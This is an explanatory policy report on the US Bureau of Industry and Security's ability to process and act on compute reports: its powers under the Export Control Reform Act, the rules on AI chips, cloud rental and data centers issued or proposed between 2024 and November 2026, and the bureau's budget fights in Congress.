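# Can the US Bureau of Industry and Security Act on Reports About Computing Power?

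## What the bureau does and how a report becomes an action

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses and polices exports of sensitive technology. Most of the items it controls are "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, as advanced computer chips and radars do. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who leads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the bureau's mission is to safeguard America's critical technology and supply chains (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a longer official version of the mission that adds foreign policy, treaty compliance and the promotion of US technological leadership.

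Training and running large AI models takes many specialized chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS has expanded its limits on the chips China can obtain since October 2022. But a company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data center in a third country, and shipping records do not show who rents them. This has led to interest in compute reports, which are filings to the government on who is using, renting, buying or building large amounts of computing power. The government has proposed several such reporting requirements and withdrawn some of them. One rule with reporting conditions took effect on November 19, 2026.

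### The law and its limits

The bureau's main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed in August 2018. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) groups it with the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The 2018 Act, now part of the U.S. Code, directs the President to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the Act, the government is to use controls only as far as necessary and after considering the effect on the US economy, and the system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The bureau implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

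The Act mainly covers items that move, and rented computing power fits it badly. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert. The November 2026 rule closes only part of this gap. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center when the sender has "knowledge" that the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The license requirement still applies to sending the chips, and when a Chinese firm rents chips inside the United States, for instance, no chip appears to be exported. A compute report could therefore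 describe something worrying that BIS has no clear power under the Act to stop.

### Three working parts

Export Administration writes the regulations and decides license applications. Its licensing offices divide the work by type of control, and its Office of Technology Evaluation uses trade data, financial data and intelligence to study whether the controls work, according to BIS's published list of offices.

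Export Enforcement decides which suspected violations to pursue and which users abroad to check. Its special agents are federal law enforcement officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and detain goods leaving the country. Analysts in its Office of Enforcement Analysis assess public and government-held information about the parties to a proposed export, and much of their work goes to the licensing side. BIS's *Enforcement leadership* page presents having agents, analysts and licensing officers in a single bureau as a strength. This arrangement also means that a new stream of reports would compete with license applications for the same staff.

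The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), which dates from fiscal year 2022, reviews foreign technology coming into the United States. It decides whether a product or service from a foreign adversary poses too great a risk to US data and networks. In January 2025 this work led to a ban on certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian components. The office is part of the bureau, but GAO treats its mission as distinct from export control.

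Some decisions come from above all three. When the bureau announced the November 2026 rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

### Licenses, checks and lists

An export license is government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review each application alongside BIS and make recommendations. Applications are approved, denied or returned without action. Review policy can change quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under certain conditions.

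An end-use check is a visit or inquiry abroad to confirm who has or will have a controlled item and how they use it. Officials make some checks before deciding on a license, to see whether the buyer is real and reliable, and others after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be.

The Entity List is a public list of foreign parties to which controlled exports need a license, which the government usually refuses. To list a party, officials must reasonably believe that it is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, identifies candidates.

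Know-your-customer checks are the only one of the four tools that companies operate. The provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it, and the government depends on how well the provider does this. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2025) required chip factories to vet new customers and report on riskier ones. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

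### From a report to an action

BIS has not published a full procedure for handling compute reports, from filing to outcome, but its powers and offices imply five steps: receipt, initial sorting, matching with other records, investigation, and action.

Receiving reports is mostly the easy step, but it first requires legal authority. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes that, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody faces a penalty for ignoring a federal request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. Once a reporting duty under the export regulations is properly in place, the penalties section of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to skip a required report or to put false statements in one. The bureau also needs a form, a secure place to keep commercial secrets, and people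 to answer filers' questions. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts 35,516 phone and email inquiries to one office in a single year, 4,755 more than the year before, and any new filing duty would add to them.

In the first sorting, a person or software decides whether a report is complete, whether it falls under the rule, and whether it deserves a closer look. Every report goes through this step, so the work grows in proportion to the number of reports. Sorting also takes expertise. A cluster of chips can run a video recommendation system or train a language model, and the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems from its data center license, so a reviewer must be able to judge whether a description of such a system is plausible. BIS has a division for AI, computers and telecommunications, which is the technical contact for that rule, and sorting would presumably rely on its engineers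 or on criteria they write.

To get a finding from a report, an analyst has to match the name in it to other information. If a report says that a Singapore company rented a large cluster, the analyst can conclude little without knowing who owns the company, whether an affiliate has been refused a license, and whether anyone has visited its offices. Matching depends above all on data, and the bureau's data are scattered. GAO found that BIS processes license applications in an unclassified system, sends them to other departments through the Defense Department's classified system, keeps its background reports on foreign parties on a separate classified website, and sends other material by classified email. Energy Department officials told GAO that searching several systems takes a lot of time and that they do not always know a background report exists. Those complaints concern license reviews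 by other departments, and BIS staff presumably have an easier time with their own files. Still, BIS officials acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers say they need. GAO recommended better access for the reviewing departments. Commerce agreed, then said in December 2025 that it planned no further response, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

BIS has suspended until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. During the suspension, tracing a customer to a listed parent gives an analyst reason for suspicion but does not by itself establish that a license is required.

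Investigation takes much more of agents' time per case than any earlier step. The legal powers are ample. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets the Secretary of Commerce demand records from anyone subject to the Act, issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce, run undercover operations, and investigate abroad where the applicable law allows it. Staff are scarcer. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the bureau has requested more agents, staff to generate leads and prosecute cases, and engineers who can determine whether an item needed a license and then testify about it in criminal cases. A compute case would need all of them, because the investigator has to establish what the customer did with the chips and, under the November rule, what the supplier knew at the time.

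Action covers several quite different things, and their costs differ just as much:

- A question to the company needs little more than a letter and the power to demand records.
- A condition on a license, such as a limit on who may use the chips, needs an open application to attach it to, and the agreement of the reviewing departments. Conditions can also slip away afterward: Defense officials pointed GAO to seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed agreed terms without consulting them. BIS acknowledged removing terms from five, as repetitive or irrelevant to the export.
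- An Entity List addition goes through the interagency committee.
- A civil penalty requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The statute allows a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also revoke a license or bar a company from exporting.
- A referral to prosecutors makes sense only where there is evidence of a willful violation, for which an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

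Showing that a company failed to file a report is far easier than showing that its customer used the chips in a forbidden way, so a bureau under pressure could end up penalizing missed filings rather than misuse.

The last step also depends on senior officials' willingness to act, which funding cannot provide. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports allegations from former Commerce officials that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Their accounts do not establish what happened, but if they are right, good leads stalled at a point where more analysts would have made no difference.

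### Capacity, and why nobody misses an unread report

The slowest step in this chain limits how many reports the whole chain can handle. Because most reports drop out along the way, the slowest step is not necessarily the one that handles the fewest cases. If a step can take *c* cases a month and a share *f* of all incoming reports reaches it, that step can keep up with *c*/*f* incoming reports a month. The chain's capacity is the smallest value of *c*/*f* among its steps.

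In an example with invented numbers, the sorters can handle 2,000 reports a month, the analysts can match 300, and the agents can open 10 investigations. If one report in five reaches the analysts and one in a hundred reaches the agents, matching can keep up with 1,500 incoming reports a month and investigation with 1,000. Capacity is therefore 1,000 reports a month, the limit of the slowest step, and hiring more sorters would not raise it. If 1,500 reports arrive each month, the agents receive 15 cases, open 10, and have 60 waiting after a year. If sharper sorting meant that only one report in two hundred needed an investigation, the agents could keep up with 2,000 reports a month, and capacity would rise to 1,500, the limit for matching. Capacity thus depends on the design of the reports as well as the number of staff. The figures for each step should count only the time left over from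 other work, since the agents and analysts also handle cases unrelated to computing.

Companies press the bureau to answer license applications, but not to act on reports. An applicant has a sale waiting and can calculate what a delay costs. If the answer is slow, it telephones the bureau and may complain to its member of Congress. A company that files a compute report has met its obligation once it files, so it expects no reply and probably doesn't want one. Outsiders cannot see the reports either, because the Act keeps such filings from the public unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The chair or ranking member of a responsible congressional committee can obtain them, as can GAO, but they would have to think to ask.

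The bureau's own statistics follow the same pattern. The selection of workload measures that GAO reproduced, covering 2013 and 2023, includes license applications, classification requests, Entity List additions, end-use checks and enforcement actions, but not reports received or read. A manager with two queues and too few people has good reason to work on the queue that draws complaints.

A report has some value even if no one reads it when it is filed. The duty to file makes a company find out who its customer is, and a false answer exposes the company to penalties. The filing also stays on record, so an agent who gets a tip about the customer two years later can compare it with what happened. That comparison, however, depends on a tip from another source.

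## The compute reports the bureau has been asked to handle

Between January 2024 and November 2026, BIS proposed or issued five rules that would bring it compute reports or make companies check who uses their chips. Two never became final, BIS abandoned a third before enforcing it, and the other two are in force. A bill in Congress would give the bureau clearer authority over rented computing power.

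The number of filings under each rule depends mainly on its threshold, and the rules use different units. Some thresholds are set in total arithmetic operations for a training run, and others in the operations a cluster of chips can perform each second. The chip rules use total processing performance (TPP). A single chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips in question. The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 per chip.

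### Cloud customers and foreign training runs: the January 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, BIS combined requirements from two executive orders in the first proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign attackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI signed in October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

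The proposal covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. Each provider would have had to keep a written customer identification program and collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have had to collect the same details for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have needed their own programs. Since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, it would have had to ask American customers too.

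Most of that information would have stayed with the provider. The provider would have sent the government a yearly certification of its program, describing how it verifies identities, how it detects malicious activity, and which foreign resellers it uses. The proposal was part of the regulations administered by OICTS, the bureau's office for foreign technology risks. An OICTS reviewer would therefore have learned how a company checks its customers, but seldom their identities.

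The training-run reports would have been much more specific. If a provider knew of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, it would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have identified the customer and its payment details. It would also have given the estimated number of operations in the run, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the customer bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had to tell the US provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to tell Commerce within 30.

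BIS left the exact definition of such a model to a later rule. Until Commerce set one, the default in Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center able to perform 10^20 operations a second. As of January 2024, no publicly known model had needed that many operations. The proposal would therefore have required every provider, large or small, to submit a document about its procedures each year, but in its first years it would have produced almost no reports about foreign customers training models on rented American chips.

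Unlike the export rules, the proposal also included a remedy suited to the reports. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and would have let Commerce forbid or restrict cloud accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in particular countries. An official who read a worrying report could then have acted on the rental itself, without having to show that anyone had exported a chip.

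### Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters: the September 2024 proposal

Executive Order 14110 also told Commerce to collect information from American companies training the most powerful models and from anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey the industries on which national defense depends. Interim duties under the order began in January 2024, and BIS ran a pilot survey that year. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the duties permanent, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*.

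A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a filing. So would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the two thresholds covered much the same companies, first when they obtained a cluster and then when they trained a model on it.

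Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS to say whether it had done either thing or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The topics included security measures, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have had seven days to respond. After its first filing, the company would have had to keep reporting for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

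BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With quarterly filing, that comes to 60 filings a year, at about 83 hours each. The bureau's standing estimate for its license application form is 29.7 minutes. These figures cover the filers' time, not the government's, and the comparison is rough because a quarter with nothing new to report would have taken little time. Still, they suggest that BIS expected perhaps five filings a month, each long and technical, and each needing someone who could write sensible follow-up questions about a frontier training run.

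The proposal came under BIS's rules for industrial surveys, which only collect information. It would not have let BIS stop a company's training run, even if the company's answers had shown that its safety testing was poor.

### The end of Executive Order 14110

Neither of the 2024 proposals had become final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 required officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American leadership in AI.

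The revocation ended the instructions to collect the quarterly reports and the reports on foreign training runs, along with the interim reporting duty that companies had been under for a year. It did not affect the customer identification program, which came from Trump's 2021 order. The statutes behind both proposals also remained, so a President who wanted quarterly reports again could order them under the Defense Production Act without new legislation. BIS would still have to take a proposal through rulemaking, and the 2024 thresholds would apply to more filers now than they would have then because training runs have grown.

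### Certifications under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes it as a three-tier worldwide licensing framework. Close allies were in the top tier, and Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, were in the bottom tier.

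Its compute reports were promises by buyers. For certain transactions in the top tier, an exporter would have had to obtain a certification from the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the chips. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside 18 eligible destinations, whether by shipping them or by renting them out over the cloud. Normally the exporter could keep the certification, but BIS had to receive it before the first export if the chips intended for a buyer exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

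That threshold would have kept the number of certifications at BIS small, since few buyers order 16,000 chips. BIS would have had much more to count in the middle tier, where each country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie notes that a country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the US government. To apply the quotas, BIS would have needed a running total of chips for each country, compiled from the licenses and shipments of every exporter that sold there.

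None of this went into operation. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS took another eighteen months to formally rescind the rule, and Morrison Foerster recalls that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because the rule had also codified older BIS guidance. The November 2026 rule ended this uncertainty by removing most of the earlier rule, including the control on model weights.

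### Customer checks for H200-class chips

Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, which moved applications for some chips to case-by-case review, applicants provide the required information in the license application rather than in a separate report. Export Administration therefore receives the information along with a request that the applicant wants answered.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. The manufacturer usually has the chips made abroad, so it must first bring them into the country. Applications to send them to China from anywhere else still face a presumption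 of denial.

Applicants must certify several things and supply evidence. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the manufacturer has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. For example, a manufacturer that has shipped 400,000 units to those customers may send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The applicant must also show that the sales will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.

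One condition requires the ultimate consignee, the buyer in China, to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties, such as those on the government's lists, from using the chips remotely. BIS sees a description of these procedures when it decides on the license, but the rule text does not require regular reports of who later logs in. To find out, the bureau would have to ask for records or visit.

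### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies now while BIS takes comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on the wording.

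#### Data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries

Chips going to a data center anywhere in the world need a license if the center provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. "D:5" is the export regulations' label for arms-embargoed countries. Perkins Coie listed 22 of them under the Diffusion Rule, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to check.

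The new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, or about 330 B200s. That is far below the thresholds of 2024. A customer running 760 H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but useful models need much less computation than that. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same TPP, so a rented cluster of that size would be at about 2.7 times the new threshold.

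An operator cannot get under the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing power over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. Separation makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. It matters less for running a finished model for many users, since different sites can serve different users. Ten unlinked centers with 750 H100s each would supply 7,500 chips with no single center above the threshold, but whether this complied would depend on how BIS reads "linked".

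The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center buys chips for permitted customers and later starts serving a D:5 company above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a license. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because this control lacks the exemption that export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

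Data centers that were already providing such services before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The wording is "obtain", so applying within that period does not appear to be enough, and BIS must decide these cases in the same 90 days. BIS will review data center applications case by case, which takes more judgment than applying a presumption of approval or denial. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

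#### Five countries and a note for American buyers

A second requirement depends on where the chips go, regardless of their total computing power. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries that the Diffusion Rule had merged into its worldwide system.

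An exporter needs no license for these five countries if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered or has an ultimate parent in the United States, and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia can therefore keep receiving chips if the party sending or transferring them files the required report. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this report an "Exclusion Note" and has a page on how to submit one.

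EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar exemption for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of online shops and social media. This exemption applies only when the reporting requirements are met.

Both filings replace a license application, and a company that can choose will nearly always prefer to file a note and ship. This moves work from a queue where applicants are waiting for an answer to one where nobody is waiting. BIS could check a claim about a company's headquarters and parent fairly easily, since both are usually a matter of public record. It would be harder to check that a cluster runs only a recommender system, because that depends on software inside somebody else's building and can change overnight.

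The number of notes will depend largely on whether companies file one for each data center or one for each delivery. An American company that equips one Malaysian data center with 20,000 chips in 40 deliveries could file one note or 40. The number of license applications depends on buyers without an American parent company in the five countries, and on how many data centers decide that their Chinese customers justify an application. Some will drop those customers or keep each below 760 H100s. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. If it does, a center could serve many Chinese firms just under the threshold without a license.

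#### Checks by companies and pressure on governments

The ownership checks that the rule requires of companies produce records that BIS can demand later, but companies do not routinely send them to BIS. The rule also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted data center chip when the designer is in a country that needs a license for such chips. A factory that can no longer clear a customer itself must turn down the order or go to BIS.

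Commerce has promised to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new license requirements and Entity List additions among the possible consequences. For this it needs information on whole countries, which exclusion notes and license applications aren't designed to provide. The governments concerned may have some of it. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, and its trade ministry told reporters it was checking whether a company called Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported chips it had brought in. Singapore's ministries said they were reviewing the rule and discussing its scope with US authorities.

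BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but neither will process the applications and notes. They may have had less reason to consider who would read the filings than an agency that had to process them itself.

### Whether the bureau may control remote access

The legal dispute goes back to the 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, reaffirmed in 2014. The export regulations govern items, but a customer who sends data to a remote machine and gets results back receives a service, and the machine does not move. BIS reasoned similarly about software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that, in the bureau's view, a company did not export a program by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

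The legality of renting computing power abroad mattered little until the chip controls on China began in 2022 and renting became a way around them. The bureau partly addressed this in a May 2025 policy statement, which warned that a license might be needed if a chip seller or cloud provider knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

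The November 2026 rule covers commercial training without declaring rental an export. It relies on the concept of a transfer within a country, which the export regulations define as a change in the end use or end user of an item inside the same foreign country. On this reading, a data center in Malaysia that starts serving a Chinese company has changed the end use of its chips, which were already subject to US jurisdiction. BIS has some reason to call the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since it has long required licenses for otherwise permitted goods when the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Because the definition covers only transfers within a foreign country, the rule does not apply to chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

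The rule is weakest in its treatment of past deployments. Operators built data centers for Chinese customers while BIS was advising, in published opinions, that renting out computing capacity was outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier deployments "significant but contestable". That description fits how the rule handles existing services. An operator that changes nothing after November 19 has made no new shipment and taken on no new customer, yet it must obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen that sanction out of caution. Refusing an operator its next chips is well within the bureau's powers, but fining it for continuing a service that BIS had once put outside the regulations would invite a dispute over the opinions.

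A court may not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to take public comments before a rule takes effect, and from most of the procedure for challenging agency rules in court. The question will most likely reach a court when a company that BIS has penalized cites the old opinions in its defense, which could take years.

Congress could settle it faster. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities the 2018 Act lets the government control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, including rental of chips inside the United States. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed in the Senate. The current version passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on January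 3, 2027.

The bill could help either side in a legal dispute over the November rule. A company challenging the rule can ask why 369 members voted to grant BIS a power it supposedly already had. BIS can answer that the rule controls chips and their use, and that the bill would cover cases the rule does not. Based on the texts, BIS seems to have the better argument, at least for new shipments. The bill matters for compute reports chiefly because it would let BIS act on a report about a Chinese customer using an American data center, though it would not itself require anyone to file one.

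### Duties in force, proposed and dead

| Duty | Who files or checks | Trigger | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for data centers serving D:5 or Macau companies | Chip exporter, or data center owner or operator | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, about 760 H100s | In force; existing services have until February 17, 2027 |
| License for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exporter or other party transferring the chips | Advanced chips going to or moving within these countries | In force |
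| Exclusion note for US-headquartered buyers | Exporter or other party transferring the chips | Use of the exemption in the five countries | In force |
| Reporting for commercial recommender systems | Party relying on the exemption | Computing used exclusively for such systems | In force |
| Customer checks on H200-class chips in China | License applicant certifies; the buyer in China checks remote users | License application for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second | In force |
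| Yearly certification of customer identification programs | US cloud providers | Offering infrastructure as a service | Proposed January 2024, never final; the 2021 order behind it survived the January 2025 revocation |
| Reports on foreign customers' training runs | US cloud providers, within 15 days | Default of 10^26 operations on a very large cluster | Proposed January 2024, never final; President Trump revoked the order behind it |
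| Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters | US developers and cluster owners, an estimated 15 at most | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 a second | Proposed September 2024, never final; President Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Buyer certifications under the AI Diffusion Rule | Ultimate consignee, through the exporter | To BIS above 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s | Dead; never enforced, formally rescinded November 2026 |
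| License power over remote access itself | No filing duty of its own | Remote Access Security Act | Bill; passed the House, not law |

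## The budget and the fights over it in Congress

BIS can require filings by publishing a rule, but only Congress can fund the staff who read them. Congress already had the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request in April 2026, about seven months before the November rule on data centers, so the request probably did not allow for the license applications and exclusion notes that the rule now brings in.

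### How the bureau gets its money

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The President sends Congress a budget request, with a justification from each agency. Appropriations committees in the House and Senate then write separate bills, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it. The bureau's money comes from the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, which also funds the FBI, the Census Bureau and NASA. The bureau received $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than 0.3% of the bill's $82.6 billion.

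The committees that oversee export controls, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, do not set the budget. They can hold hearings and write letters about it, and much of the public argument has taken place in those hearings and letters.

When no bill is ready by October 1, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate and normally bars them from starting new activities. Most such resolutions last weeks or months, but the one that President Trump signed on March 15, 2025 covered the rest of the fiscal year. A late increase is also less useful because it leaves less time to recruit. The 2026 law came on January 23, 2026, when a little over eight months of the fiscal year remained. In its 2026 request, BIS asked for $122 million of the total to remain available until spent, which would let it use that money after the fiscal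 year ended.

### Requests and results since 2023

| Fiscal year | President's request ($ millions) | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 199.5 | 191.4 | 199.6 | 191.0 |
| 2024 | 222.4 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 |
| 2025 | 223.4 | 186.7 | 206.0 | 191.0, of which the administration withheld 20.0 |
| 2026 | 303.0 | 303.0 | 211.0 | 235.0 |
| 2027 | 450.0 | 450.0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

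These figures come from bills at different stages. The 2023 Senate figure comes from a bill that the committee's chairman introduced. The 2024 House figure comes from a draft that the full committee never took up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for CJS*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 CJS Appropriations* (2025) shows that $50 million of the Senate committee's 2025 figure was emergency money, a label that mattered later that year.

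Each year, Congress has given BIS less than the President requested, and the gap has widened as the requests have grown. BIS received 96% of the request in 2023, about 86% in 2024 and 2025, and 78% in 2026. The final 2026 figure was much closer to the Senate's than to the House's. Still, BIS's 2026 increase of $44 million, or 23%, was unusual in a bill whose total hardly changed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows.

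The House bill for 2027 again matches the request, at $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The same bill would cut the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, by $142 million. The last confirmed step is the full committee's vote to send the bill forward, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee advances FY27 commerce, justice and science spending bill*. If Congress has relied on a continuing resolution since October, BIS is handling the first filings under the November rule on roughly its 2026 budget.

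A compromise might roughly resemble the 2026 result, in which Congress granted 39% of the requested increase. The same share of this year's requested $215 million increase would bring the bureau's budget to about $319 million, well short of the requested $450 million but still its largest to date.

### Growth after inflation

The longest consistent series comes from GAO. Between fiscal 2013 and 2024, the bureau's appropriation grew by about $97 million (104%), or about $66 million (52%) after inflation. Starting in 2013 makes the growth look somewhat larger, because that year's figure reflects an $8.2 million rescission, in which Congress took back money it had already provided.

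This growth was uneven. From 2016 to 2021 the appropriation rose from $112.5 million to $133 million, or 3.4% a year, only slightly faster than inflation. 60% of the 2013 to 2024 increase came in 2022 and 2023, including $22 million from a law on aid to Ukraine. BIS spent most of that money on controls against Russia and on setting up OICTS. Export Administration ended the period with almost the same number of funded positions as it had at the start.

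The budget then stayed flat for three years. If prices kept rising at 2.7% a year, $191 million bought about 5% less in 2025 than in 2023, and the $171 million that the administration left the bureau bought about 15% less. On the same assumption, the 2026 budget is about 14% larger than the 2023 budget in real terms. A 2027 budget of $450 million would be worth more than twice the 2023 budget, a far larger change than any in GAO's series.

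### More money or a different policy

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, told a defense forum in December 2023 that BIS's budget was too small for its work. She compared the roughly $200 million to the cost of a few fighter jets and urged Congress to fund the bureau properly. Controls on chips for China and on exports to Russia had greatly increased what BIS had to check, and smugglers can evade such controls through a single unmonitored reseller.

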